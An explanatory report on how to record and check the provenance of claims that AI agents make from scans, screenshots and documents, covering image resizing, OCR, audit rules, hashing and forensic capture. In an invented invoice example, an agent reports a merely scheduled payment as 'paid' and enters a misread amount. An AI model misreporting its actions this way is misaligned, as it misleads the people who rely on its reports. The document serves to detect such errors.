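# Provenance Requirements for Claims Made by AI Agents Reading Screenshots and Documents

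## How an AI agent turns a screen or a page into a claim

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a task, feeds it documents or screenshots, and carries out the clicks and keystrokes that the model returns. Companies use such agents to process invoices, search contracts and operate software designed for people. When the agent finishes, it reports what it found and what it did. Each checkable statement in that report is a claim. The person who receives a claim often has not seen the page or screen behind it, and so depends on the claim's provenance, which is the documented history of the source and of the claim drawn from it. W3C's *PROV DM*, a web standard for describing provenance, treats it as a record of the people, organisations, things and activities involved in producing something.

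In an invented case, an agent receives a five-page scanned invoice and an instruction to pay it. The total on page 3 is €18,460.00, but the agent swaps two digits and reports €18,640.00, which is €180 too much. It then opens a bank portal and enters a payment for the wrong amount. The portal displays "scheduled", but the agent reports "paid". Both reports are false, but the second error differs from the first because the agent may well have read "scheduled" correctly and still reported something else.

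### Before the model receives the image

A scan starts as a grid of brightness measurements, which the scanner's software compresses into a file. Numbers can already change at this stage. Kriesel documented this in 2013 in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, using common office machines with optical character recognition (OCR, the conversion of pictured text into characters) switched off. On a scanned construction plan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres and a much larger room next to it as 14. In a cost table, a 65 became an 85, which was noticed only because the figures in such tables usually ascend.

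Compression caused the errors. The software cut the page into small patches, grouped those that looked alike, and stored one patch per group to use in place of the rest, so a 6 could come back as a crisp 8. One machine repeated the same errors on every run, while another produced new ones each time. Xerox confirmed the bug, which was by then eight years old, and in 2015 Germany's federal office for information security banned the image format involved, JBIG2, from archival use. Kriesel blames the encoding rather than the format, which also has a lossless mode that stores the differences between patches. A person or machine can read such a file correctly and still get the wrong number.

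Some systems sharpen a poor image before reading it, which carries a similar risk. In *Learning What to Degrade*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) blurred and shrank good images, restored them by several methods, and had a vision-language model (one that takes images and text and produces text) describe each version. Other language models then scored how well each description agreed with the description of the original. The degraded images scored 65.75 out of 100. Cautious restoration methods added between 0.24 and 0.84 points. Two generative methods, which fill in detail based on what they have learned images look like, lowered the score by 5.71 and 2.27 points, although they scored best on standard measures of image quality. In one example they turned a blurred phone number into clean digits, some of them wrong. The scores measure agreement between machine descriptions rather than factual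 accuracy, so the sizes of these changes deserve some caution. *Task-driven real-world super-resolution of document scans* (2025) describes the same fault in scanned print, where the processed image shows plausible strokes that the real text does not contain.

The service may then shrink the image. Vision-language models process an image as a grid of square patches, and providers limit the number of patches. Under the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a patch measures 28 by 28 pixels, and models on the standard tier accept at most 1,568 patches and 1,568 pixels on the longer side. An A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch (dpi) has 1,075 by 1,520 pixels. It is within the length limit but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches, so the service reduces it to 924 by 1,307 pixels, losing about a quarter of them. Scanning at a higher resolution does not help, because the service also reduces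 a 300-dpi scan of that page, 2,480 by 3,508 pixels, to 924 by 1,307, or roughly 112 dpi. On the high-resolution tier, which Anthropic's *Vision* lists for Claude 4.7 and later models, the 300-dpi scan would keep a little under 200 dpi.

Other providers set different limits. By default, OpenAI passes a page of that size to GPT-6 Astra at full resolution but limits the older GPT-5.4 to 2,500 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Google's *Media resolution* recommends a medium setting for PDFs and reserves the highest for uses such as operating a computer. Two models can therefore receive the same invoice at quite different resolutions, and a reader cannot tell this from the answer. Anthropic offers a setting that rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, but it does not cover PDF pages, which the service converts to images at dimensions the customer does not control.

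Anthropic says Claude receives no metadata from images, and OpenAI says its models process neither metadata nor original file names. A model therefore cannot learn from the image file when someone made a scan or which machine they used. Whoever runs the agent has to keep that information separately.

### From pixels to words

OCR software locates the print on a page and returns characters, usually with the position of each word. *Towards Reliable and Interpretable Document Question Answering via VLMs* (Chen, Giovannini and colleagues, 2025) points out that misread characters, missing text and layout errors pass into every system that builds on the extracted text. A vision-language model can skip this stage and read the image directly. It writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece is a likely continuation given the image and the words so far.

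That way of reading draws on knowledge that isn't in the pixels. A model can work out that a smudged word beside an amount must be "Total", but the surrounding language gives almost no help with the amount itself, because €18,640.00 is as believable a total as €18,460.00. Chen and colleagues also found that models often answer correctly and then point to the wrong part of the page, which they attribute to training that rewards predicting the next piece of text and not locating it. How often models misread has to be measured, but providers name some of the conditions in which it happens. Anthropic warns of mistakes on low-quality, rotated or very small images, and OpenAI advises users to enlarge small text.

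The model then reasons about what it has read, and this step leaves the least evidence. An invoice may show a net total, a gross total and a balance carried forward, and the model has to select the one the instruction means. It may also add tax, convert a currency or apply a discount. A reader who sees only the final figure cannot tell a reasoning error from a misreading. In the invented case, the scanner, the resizing, the reading or a later copying step could have swapped the digits, and the result would still be "€18,640.00".

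### From words to an action and a report

To pay the invoice, the agent has to work through a sequence of screens. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 computer tasks, runs its agents in a loop. At each step, the model receives the task, the current screenshot and the three most recent steps with their screenshots. It writes a short reflection and an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The surrounding program executes the action, waits for the screen to settle, takes a new screenshot and adds everything to the trajectory, the recorded sequence of observations and actions. The loop ends when the model marks the task as done or impossible, or when it runs out of steps or time.

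Three steps is a short memory for tasks that took people 67.5 steps on average. An agent built this way will probably no longer have the image of page 3 when it reaches the amount field in the bank portal. It then types a figure from its own earlier text and can't check it against the page. Shen and colleagues list the loss of copied information when agents move between applications as a common failure.

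They also describe failures at the last step, where the screen looks right but the application has not saved or committed the change. In a mock online bank, one agent submitted the same transfer twice. In a mock travel service, an agent made five confirmed bookings, including one duplicate, and missed one it should have made. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. These averages give equal weight to each of six platforms and to a small group of tasks that span two devices. The benchmark scores only the state in which the agent leaves the software, not what the agent reports.

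In the invoice case, the portal's word "scheduled" means that the bank has an instruction to pay later. The account may lack funds on the day, or someone may cancel the order, so an agent that reports the invoice as "paid" adds a fact that the screen did not contain.

### Screenshots, text layers, page code and accessibility trees

A page or screen can reach a model as text as well as an image. Many PDFs contain a text layer, the stored characters that let a person search and copy. If accounting software exported the invoice, the text layer holds the digits as the software wrote them. A plain scan has no text layer unless OCR software added one, along with any errors it made. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes a service that converts each page into an image and supplies the extracted text alongside it, so a claim can rest on either. If the two disagree, the answer alone doesn't show which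 one the model used. Google's Gemini models read PDFs visually but receive other document types as plain text, without charts or formatting.

An agent reading a web page can also use the code from which the browser draws it. This code contains elements that never appear on screen, and *Building Browser Agents* (2025) finds it too bulky to be practical as model input in real applications. Many agents instead use the accessibility tree, a structured description of the screen that software provides for screen readers and similar aids. It lists buttons, fields and headings with their names and current states. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) gives an example of what this adds. A screenshot can show the word "Send", but it usually doesn't show whether the word belongs to an enabled button, or what change on the screen would confirm success. The tree can often show directly whether the word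 belongs to an enabled button.

Trees also have gaps, because developers describe some elements and not others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined more than 17 million interface elements in two collections of Android screens. In the 2024 collection, 57% of the elements counted as needing a written description had one. The true share is somewhat higher, because some of the images counted are decorative and need no description. Input controls such as text fields, checkboxes and switches were the worst-described group, at 27%, and they include the fields where a payment agent types an amount.

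Agent software then trims the tree before the model receives it. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) compares a rich version of the tree with a simple one that omits details such as whether a field is required or a button opens a menu. The rich version is much longer and harder to train on. *Region4Web* (2026) describes a common filter that removes unnamed container elements, which flattens grouped items into one list. On a bank's overview page, this could separate the word "scheduled" from the payment it describes.

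Liu and colleagues conclude that an agent should combine the forms, starting with the tree, then OCR text, then the screenshot itself, and record which source supported each action. With their tool, the coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of desktop tasks, up from 41.1%. But page code, tree and screenshot all describe what the user's own machine displays, so even a perfect combination of them can't confirm what is in the bank's ledger, which is stored elsewhere.

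### Five kinds of claim

An agent's report usually mixes statements that need quite different proof. "Invoice settled in full, no late fee" contains at least three.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | "The total is €18,460.00" | A legible image of that spot on page 3 |
| Interpretation | "This clause allows termination" | The whole clause, the terms it depends on, and reasons for the reading |
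| Calculation | "The line items add up to the total" | Every input figure with its place, and the arithmetic |
| Absence | "No other fee is listed" | All five pages, and evidence that the agent read each one legibly |
| Outcome | "The payment was sent" | The bank's own record of the executed transfer |

Transcription is the easiest to check, since anyone who can read the page can quickly verify it. An image of a contract clause proves only that the words are there, and two lawyers may still disagree about their effect. A calculation can produce a false total even when the arithmetic is right, for example when an agent correctly adds 20% tax to a net amount it misread.

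Claims of absence are hard to support because there is no location to cite. A single missing page can undermine them, as can a footnote that became illegible when the service shrank the image. Claims about an action's outcome need proof from the system the action was supposed to change. The invoice is not evidence of the outcome, and a screenshot taken at the moment of the click is too early to show it.

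### Authentic, reliable and accurate

Even a perfect transcription does not establish that a document should be believed. Archivists assess a record's authenticity, reliability and accuracy separately. *The Long-Term Preservation of Authentic Electronic Records* (Duranti, 2001) sets out the terms that the international research project InterPARES adopted. A record is authentic if it is what it purports to be and is free from tampering and corruption. It is reliable if people can trust it as a statement of fact, which Duranti makes the sole responsibility of the record's creator. Later custodians can protect a reliable record but cannot make an unreliable one true. A record is accurate if its data are correct, precise and free of distortion. The InterPARES Trust glossary, which grew out of this research, includes in its entry for *accuracy* the archivists' view that only an analysis of the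 content can establish its truth.

A hash is a short value that a program computes from a file, and any change to the file changes the value. If two files have the same hash, they are, for practical purposes, identical. This test is stricter than the archivists' idea of integrity, under which a record is intact as long as its identity is clear and its message is unaltered. Saving the invoice in a newer format changes the hash, but an archivist would still consider it the same invoice. However, a hash can't reveal errors that were already in the file when it was computed, such as a false 8 in a scan.

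Suppose the supplier billed the same ten hours of work twice. The invoice is authentic, since it comes from the supplier, nobody has altered it, and the hash matches, but its total is wrong. If an agent copies the total correctly, its claim about what the document says is true, but a claim that the company owes that amount would be false.

A copy can also be accurate but have no provenance. For example, a colleague types "€18,460.00" into a chat message, correct to the cent, with no file, page or sender attached. If the colleague had typed €18,640.00 by mistake, an auditor who has only the message could not detect the error.

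## Writing the requirement: what each claim must carry

A company that wants to catch such errors might instruct its software that "the agent must cite its sources", but almost any answer satisfies that instruction. An agent that attaches the whole invoice has cited a source, and so has one that writes "see page 3" beside the wrong amount. The instruction doesn't specify which statements need a citation, what the citation must contain or who checks the statement against its source, so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same answer complies.

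### From an instruction to a rule

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds the same weakness in statements that organisations make about their agents. Such a claim is auditable once its author has specified four things, before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, with its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which an auditor must be able to obtain and whose writers the claim names
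- the decision rule that leads from the records to a verdict

The definition adapts a step from assurance work, where a practitioner checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting an engagement. A claim such as "Our agent is safe" would fail this check before anyone examined the logs.

In Zhao's example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The auditable version covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Each email must be covered by a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. The claim is checked against three separately written records: the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of permissions and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. This version is much narrower than the original because it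 ignores emails without attachments and accepts one approval for a whole batch, so meeting it does not show that a person approves every external email.

Zhao deals with claims about agents, and nobody has tested the definition on claims made by agents. It needs little adaptation, because none of the four elements depends on who makes the claim. For the invoice agent, the rule could read as follows.

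> Rule 4, version 2, applies to every amount that the agent enters in a payment form in December 2026. The archive must hold the original scan, and the agent must record the page and rectangle from which it read the amount. A second reader, who sees that part of the scan but not the agent's answer, types the amount. The claim passes if the two amounts match and fails if they differ. It stays undecided if the scan is missing or the second reader cannot read the amount.

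The main improvement in this rule is that an agent can fail it. The wording still needs to be tested on someone who did not write it. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) describes a format for the evidence behind agent experiments. Zhu and Chang reviewed their specification critically and froze it before writing any software, but it still turned out to be ambiguous to an independent reader.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

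Zhao's decision rule has three verdicts. A claim about a set of actions is contradicted when the records establish a single violation. It is supported only when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that every action complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

A missing log entry counts as evidence only when the log that should contain it is complete, as two of the firm's emails show. One went to a press address after a user clicked a confirmation in the agent's chat window. The server's log was complete for that period and contained no permission for the email, which contradicts the claim that it was permitted. The agent's log listed no permission for the other email either, but the server's log for that hour had been lost in a storage migration. The permission may have existed, so the verdict is undecidable, and Zhao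 reports the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

Nor can a missing record count as support. Zhu and Chang give the reason as a condition on evidence. Let τ be everything that happened in one run, c(τ) whether the claim is true in that run, and φ(τ) the evidence that somebody kept. The evidence is sufficient for the claim only if, for every pair of possible runs,

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

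Suppose the company keeps only the agent's answer, "€18,460.00". The page may have shown that amount, or it may have shown €18,640.00 and the agent misread it. The company's file is identical in both cases, so a reviewer who returns either "supported" or "contradicted" for that file will be wrong in one of them. Zhao proves as a lemma that a sound rule must return "undecidable" when the records are the same but the truth differs.

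Ordinary records often fail this condition. Zhu and Chang tested which of 12 claims about simulated trading between agents could be settled by different kinds of records. Final results, transcripts with results, and generic signed receipts each settled none. Their own format settled all 12, but they designed it for those claims, so the other formats' failures are more informative. The transcripts, for instance, left out the buyer's private valuations, just as a transcript of an invoice agent's messages can leave out the page the agent read.

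Two drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, contain similar verdicts. *The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) requires a checker that cannot finish its work to return "unverifiable" and forbids it to report the record as valid. *The verification.\* Constraint Family* (Krausz, 2026) separates a check that ran without settling the matter from one that never ran, and adds a code for failures of the checker's own tools. Krausz gives the example of a web host that two parties probed over the same nineteen days. One probed at a high rate and received 3,008 "too many requests" responses, while the other looked once a day and received none. The first party's own behaviour caused the refusals, so it would be a mistake to report them as a fact about the host. An agent makes the same mistake if it reports "the portal lists no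 payment" after the page failed to load.

An operator could use a third verdict, "undecidable", as an excuse, since one who keeps few records would rarely be contradicted. Naming the missing record helps somewhat. A stronger remedy is for the company to withhold payment after an "undecidable" verdict until someone has looked at the page. This delays some correct payments, but the burden falls on the party that could have kept the record.

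### What each piece of evidence leaves open

Readers may conclude too much even from a supported claim. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore proposes that every evidence claim have six parts: the event, the property the evidence is meant to show, the mechanism that shows it, the assumptions, the limitation and the threat it guards against.

In Brömme's example, the event is a human approval, and the property is that somebody recorded it. The mechanism is a signed record, a reference to the previous record, and a hash deposited with an outside service. It depends on the approver's key being valid, logging having been active, and the relevant policy version still being available. The stated limitation is that none of this establishes whether the approver had the authority to approve, or whether the decision was wise or legally sufficient. The threat is that someone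 later denies or alters the approval.

Brömme also describes what common security mechanisms do and don't establish. A hash shows that a file matches an earlier commitment, but the contents may be false. An outside timestamp shows that the commitment existed by a certain time, which may be long after the event. A signature links a record to a key but doesn't show that the signer was honest. For the invoice, a hash of the scan protects against later editing, assuming the mailroom computed it right after scanning.

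The model comes from a single-author working paper that doesn't test it, and it does not yet explain how to combine claims or resolve conflicts between them. The limitation is probably its most useful part for an agent's report, because when a claim passes a decision rule like Zhao's, the next reader can see from the written limitation what the pass doesn't cover.

### Eight requirements

Each of the eight requirements below is adapted from an older practice, but the list itself is new. No standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested the requirements as a set. The older practices overlap a good deal. For example, auditors also save sources, and journalists also seek independent confirmation.

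The requirements to save the source and record capture details come from digital forensics. Examiners copy a disk before they study it, so that others can repeat the work. For an agent, the saved source is the file exactly as it arrived, before any software resizes, sharpens or converts it. A link is not enough, because the page behind it can change. Examiners also record which tool made the copy, when, and with what settings. An agent should record these details too, along with the size at which the model received the image. Without these details, nobody could later tell whether an invoice had passed through one of the copiers Kriesel tested, or whether the model had worked from a reduced image of the page.

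An agent's claim needs to include the same information about its source's origin that journalists and archivists look for. Journalists ask who took a photograph and how it reached them, and archivists document who created a record and who has held it since. The claim also needs to separate what someone has confirmed about the origin from what appears only in the document itself, such as a letterhead, which a fraudster can copy.

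Each claim must carry an exact location, a requirement borrowed from citation practice. A footnote gives a page number so that the reader does not have to search the whole book. For a scan, the location is the file, the page and a rectangle, together with the dimensions of the image in which the agent measured the rectangle. The dimensions are needed because the image may have been resized. If a service shrinks a page from 2,480 pixels wide to 924, a point 650 pixels from the left edge of the small image is about 1,745 pixels from the left edge of the scan.

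The cited passage must also support the claim, which is a separate requirement because a pointer can be accurate and still prove nothing. A rectangle drawn tightly around "€18,460.00" doesn't show whether the figure is the total or a balance carried forward, so it must include the label. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that connects an agent's conclusions to files, actions and checks through links such as "supports" and "checked_by". An ordinary program extracts the events from the session's records, but an AI agent draws the links. The paper describes this added structure as an interpretation, so a "supports" link is itself a claim that someone needs to check.

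An agent should mark doubt character by character, as editors of damaged texts do when they distinguish the letters they can see from those they are unsure of and those they have supplied. A reviewer can locate the doubtful digit from "€18,4[6]0.00, bracketed digit faint" but not from a confidence score of 94% for the whole answer. If the agent had no doubts, it should write "none", because an empty field could also mean that it never considered the question.

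Auditing contributes completeness. ISA 315, an international auditing standard that Zhao draws on, separates the question of whether recorded events happened from the question of whether every event is on record. For an invoice, this means asking whether the agent read all the pages, including one that might hold a credit note. Brömme offers a ratio for recorded events that also works for pages:

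C = M / N

Here N is the number of items that should be present, and M is the number found and validated. N must come from a source other than the records under test. If the scanner skips a page of the five-page invoice, an agent that counts the pages in the file will report four out of four. The printed footer "page 1 of 5" shows that N is 5, so C = 4/5.

Auditors also look for evidence that the audited party did not write, and an independent check provides it. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) says that an agent's records of its own work are useful but insufficient proof for a third party. The checker should work from the saved source without seeing the agent's answer. A person or a different model is preferable, because the same model may well misread the same faint digit twice. The checker can also be wrong, and Brömme recommends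 that people periodically compare samples of an auditing agent's findings with the underlying records.

The eight fields do not matter equally for every claim. Zhu and Chang removed 13 groups of fields from their format, one group at a time, and each removal left at least one claim unsettled. For the invoice, the effect depends more on which field is missing. Without the saved source, nobody can settle what the total was. Without the exact location, a reviewer can still find the total but has to search five pages. Without the origin, the reviewer can settle what the page shows but not whether the supplier sent it. A company that can't record every field should drop the exact location before the saved source.

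### What standards bodies offer so far

As of early December 2026, no standard for claims that agents make from scans and screenshots appears to have come from the IETF, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), W3C or C2PA, a coalition that develops provenance standards for media files. Most related work concerns agents' actions, and much of it is still in draft.

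NIST began a programme on agent standards in February. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the programme's three pillars as industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's July draft documentation templates cover datasets and models but, as Zhao points out, leave entire systems to future work.

ISO's closest project is ISO/IEC 24970, which covers the logging of events in AI systems, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that neither this standard nor its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was final. In September, Zhao found the ISO text still at the final-draft stage and could not read either document. Either standard may cover documents that a system has read, but event logging does not in itself require linking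 a statement to a place on a page.

The IETF material consists largely of individual drafts, which have no formal standing and expire after six months. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four kinds of record, covering interactions, actions, delegation and changes in authorisation. Their sample action record identifies the agent, the user, the calendar service and the operation "create_event", but it has no field for what the calendar displayed. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) draws eleven shared requirements for logs from eleven legal and industry frameworks. These include timestamps, recorded inputs and outputs, and protection against tampering, which would cover many of the capture details, but none of the eleven requirements ties a statement to its place in an input. The February version of that draft expired in August.

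Krausz's draft comes nearest, because its signed receipts concern factual claims that an agent relies on before acting. For each source, the receipt gives the address, the retrieval time and a hash of any content the issuer received. The draft also lists what a receipt does not prove, including that the issuer disclosed every source and that the retrieval time is true. Its source entries have no field for a page or a region. Krausz says that anything ambiguous should halt the action, but a source without a hash only makes the evidence check "unknown", which does not stop the agent.

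C2PA's format attaches a signed history to a media file. This history can help show where the file came from, but it does not cover what an agent later reads in the file. W3C's PROV can express that a claim came from a document, but users decide how much detail to record.

### One record that passes and one that fails

Without a standard form, a company has to design its own. The table uses invented entries to apply the eight requirements and Rule 4 to the invoice. Record B describes the misreading.

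| Field | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "The total is €18,460.00" (transcription) | "The total is €18,640.00" (transcription) |
| Rule | Rule 4, version 2 | Rule 4, version 2 |
| Saved source | Original five-page scan with its hash, in an archive the agent cannot change | Text of all five pages with its hash, in the same archive |
| Capture details | Mailroom scanner, 2 December 2026, 09:14 UTC, 300 dpi, lossless; model name and version; page 3 reached the model at 924 × 1,307 pixels | Text extraction by the agent, 2 December 2026, 09:21 UTC; model name and version |
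| Origin | Arrived by post; accounts staff confirmed the invoice with the supplier by telephone | Same |
| Exact location | Page 3, rectangle from (1,180, 2,905) to (2,210, 2,968) in the 2,480 × 3,508 scan | Page 3, line 41 of the text |
| Support | The rectangle shows "Total due €18,460.00" | Line 41 reads "Total due €18,640.00" |
| Marked doubt | The 6 is faint in the reduced image and clear in the scan | None |
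| Completeness | 5 of 5 pages legible; page count from the printed footer | 5 of 5 pages |
| Independent check | A clerk read the rectangle without seeing the agent's answer: €18,460.00 | A second model compared the claim with line 41: match |
| Writers of the records | Scanner software, agent, accounts staff, clerk | Agent, accounts staff, second model |
| Does not establish | That the company owes the amount | That the company owes the amount |
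| Verdict | Supported | Undecidable |

Record B's claim is wrong, even though every field is filled in, the hash is valid, and the citation leads to a line that matches the claim exactly. The agent misread the page while producing the text file, so the saved source contains the same error. A second model confirmed the match, but it compared the claim with that text file, not with the original page.

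The verdict on Record B is "undecidable" even though the claim is false, because a page that showed €18,640.00 would have left the same record. The verdict would be the same if the agent had read the page correctly and written €18,460.00 throughout, because a reviewer who has only the text file can't distinguish a correct reading from a misreading. The reviewer can still name the missing record, which is the scan of page 3. If the mailroom still has it, the clerk can read the amount and the verdict on Record B becomes "contradicted".

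An arithmetic check might have revealed the problem earlier. Suppose page 3 also lists a net amount of €15,383.33 and 20% tax of €3,076.67. These add up to €18,460.00, which conflicts with line 41. The conflict shows that something is wrong, but someone still has to look at the scan to find out whether the agent misread the total or the supplier printed the wrong one.

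## Capturing the screen or file so that it can be checked later

Record B ended as "undecidable" because nobody had saved the page that the agent read. The mailroom can scan the invoice again if it still has the paper, but once the agent has closed the bank portal, nobody can bring back what it showed two minutes earlier.

Investigators who gather evidence from websites have long had to capture it so that it can be checked later. OHCHR's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), which the UN human rights office wrote with the University of California, Berkeley, guides people who investigate war crimes and other abuses from public posts, videos and websites. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Acquiring Online Content* (2024), from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, gives similar guidance to forensic examiners and lawyers. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification,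 collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), also known as ISO/IEC 27037, is an international standard that covers computers, phones and networks. Courts have their own rules on whether to admit evidence captured this way, but the procedures are also useful outside court.

### The forensic procedure in order

The examiner first records the circumstances of the capture. OHCHR sets a minimum of three items for a web page: its full address, its source code, and an image of the whole page with the date and time. The examiner should also note who made the capture, the machine's network address, and any assumed identity used to reach the page. The machine's clock should be synchronized with a network time server. SWGDE adds the browser, the local time zone, and the complete sequence of addresses, because the last part of a long address can determine what the site displays.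 For an agent in a bank portal, the equivalent of an assumed identity is the user account it logged in with.

The examiner then hashes the files. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, recommends hashing as close to collection as possible, since any change made before hashing goes unnoticed. OHCHR's sample form has a field for a list of all the hashes and another for the hash of that list, so a single value can protect the whole collection.

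After capture, the original stays unchanged. OHCHR calls it the evidentiary copy and says to keep it in the format the examiner found it in. Converting a file to PDF, for instance, strips out its metadata. Examiners analyze only working copies, which are kept in a separate storage system if possible.

The last element is the chain of custody, the record of who held or handled the evidence, when, and what they did to it. For the scan in Record A, an invented log could look like this:

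| Time (UTC) | Handler | Action | Hash begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:06 | Scanner software | Wrote five pages to one file and hashed it | 5e1c |
| 09:14:09 | Archive | Stored the file as read-only; hash matched | 5e1c |
| 09:20:40 | Agent's software | Copied the file and made a 924 × 1,307 image of page 3 | b07a (new file) |
| 09:20:41 | Agent's software | Sent the new image to the model | b07a |
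| 11:32:10 | Clerk | Opened a working copy and read the total | 5e1c |

The third line matters most for an agent because it records that the model worked from a different file and how that file was made from the original.

### What a hash can show

A hash function combines every byte of a file, in a fixed series of steps, into a value of fixed length. SHA-256, which NIST approves, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different value, so a reviewer comparing the values can tell that two files differ, but not where or by how much.

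The comparison is reliable only if the stored hash has not been changed. Guttman and colleagues describe how someone with access to both the evidence and its hash could alter the evidence, hash it again and overwrite the old value. They want the hash kept where the examiner cannot change it, and accept a paper printout if nothing better is available. In an agent system, neither the agent nor the account it runs under should have write access to the stored hashes. They also warn about two older hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, because an attacker can prepare two different files that share a hash. They tolerate these functions where necessary, but a new system has no reason to use them.

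A hash mismatch does not prove tampering, because saving a screenshot again can change its hash even if every pixel stays the same, and stored data can decay. Guttman and colleagues advise keeping a second copy as a replacement. Hashing a large file in blocks also helps, because a mismatch then casts doubt on only one block.

A match, for its part, covers only the time since hashing, so a forged invoice that the mailroom hashed on arrival will pass too.

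### What a trusted timestamp adds

A hash contains no date. The computer's own clock may be wrong, or its operator may have set it back, so a company that needs to prove a time to outsiders has to involve someone else. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, specify how this works:

1. The company's software sends the hash of a file to a time-stamping authority, usually with a large random number.
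2. The authority checks that it knows the hash function and that the hash has the right length. It never receives the file.
3. It adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with a key reserved for this purpose, and returns it as a token.
4. The company's software checks the signature and the hash. If it sent a random number, it also checks that the same number came back, which rules out an old reply.

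A reviewer can later hash the stored file, compare the result with the hash in the timestamp token and check the authority's signature. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the file existed no later than the stated time, within the accuracy of the authority's clock.

The company could still take a screenshot of the word "scheduled" on Monday, have it timestamped on Wednesday, and present it as Wednesday's status. The token doesn't identify the requester. The authority receives only a hash, so it will also timestamp a forged screenshot.

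Requesting a token immediately after every capture keeps the gap small if the operator is honest. Requesting one token for the list of hashes at the end of a task is simpler, but it dates the end of the task, not the individual screens. A log of network traffic, which SWGDE recommends where relevant, can help date the screens because web servers usually include a date in their replies. The operator could edit that log, since it is a file on their own machine, so it is better for detecting a wrong clock than for detecting dishonesty.

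### Why a screenshot alone is weak evidence

SWGDE ranks the ways to capture a page by how much they preserve. It prefers utilities, especially those that query the site's programming interface, which can return data that the page doesn't display. Saving the page from the browser comes second. Screenshots come last. SWGDE calls them the "least forensically sound" method and says examiners should always combine them with the others. It still recommends taking screenshots because they may be the only way to preserve everything the user saw.

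Screenshots rank low because anyone can use an ordinary browser's developer tools to change "rejected" to "executed" on their own screen and capture the result. The pixels keep no trace of the edit. Even a screenshot of an unedited page leaves out link targets and everything beyond the edge of the window. Browser extensions can also change what the page shows. SWGDE names translators and pop-up blockers, and advises examiners to work on a clean machine without unnecessary software.

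Page code fills some of these gaps, but it has to be saved as it stood in the browser when the agent took the screenshot, because many sites first send an almost empty page that scripts then fill with data. If the saved code and the screenshot both show "scheduled" next to the right payment reference, a forger would have had to alter both consistently. That is harder than altering one, though not very hard for someone who controls the machine.

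A reviewer can check a claim about what SWGDE calls a static site, which displays the same content to everyone, by opening the address. On a dynamic site, the content depends on the visitor's account, browser and location and on the time of the visit. The agent can correctly report a payment as "scheduled" on 2 December even though a reviewer who opens the portal two days later finds "executed" and a colleague with fewer permissions finds no payment at all.

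ISO/IEC distinguishes repeatability, getting the same result in the same environment, from reproducibility, getting it in a different one. Neither is possible on the live portal after the status changes, so the reviewer has to check the claim against the capture. SWGDE recommends taking several captures of volatile content, which would at least show when the status changed. The claim should also state the conditions of the capture so that it doesn't go beyond the evidence. "The flight costs €212" may be true only for one account, in one country, at one minute.

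### Capture rules for agents

An agent has an advantage over a human investigator because its software already takes screenshots. With Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, for example, the customer's program takes them, so it can save and hash each image before the model receives it. The program should also write the capture record, because a time or address supplied by the model would be another claim to check. Agents usually run on a sandboxed machine with a virtual display, which comes close to SWGDE's clean computer.

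The program should save both the full-size original of each image and the reduced version given to the model. The original shows what was on the screen, but a reviewer also needs the reduced version to judge whether the model could have read it. If only the reduced version is saved, the reviewer may be unable to make out a blurred digit. With both, the reviewer can tell whether the model misread the image or resizing removed the detail it needed.

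It is simple to save a screenshot as the model will see it. Anthropic rejects oversized screenshots from its computer tool instead of shrinking them, so the customer's program has to resize them. For a standard-tier model, the program reduces a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel screenshot to 1,456 by 819, which removes about 42% of the pixels. The program then has the image that the model will see, except for a blank margin that the service adds at the right and bottom.

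A company that wants to keep the exact image of each PDF page has to convert the pages itself and send them as pictures, instead of leaving the conversion to the service. It should also save the original PDF and, if there is a text layer, the text it extracted and sent. Ready-made agents can also change what a screenshot shows. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code automatically shrinks every screenshot and leaves out the user's terminal window, even though the window stays visible on the screen. Even a full-size capture from such a tool may therefore differ from what a person at the desk saw.

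Two features of Anthropic's tool can leave gaps in the record. Claude can zoom in on part of the screen and get a separate image at full resolution. If it read the amount from that image, an archive of only the full screenshots lacks the source. Claude can also request several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and another click, with a screenshot only at the end. In that case, no image shows the form just before the agent submitted it. The customer's program can prevent this by taking its own screenshots before and after any action that changes something, even if it never sends them to the model.

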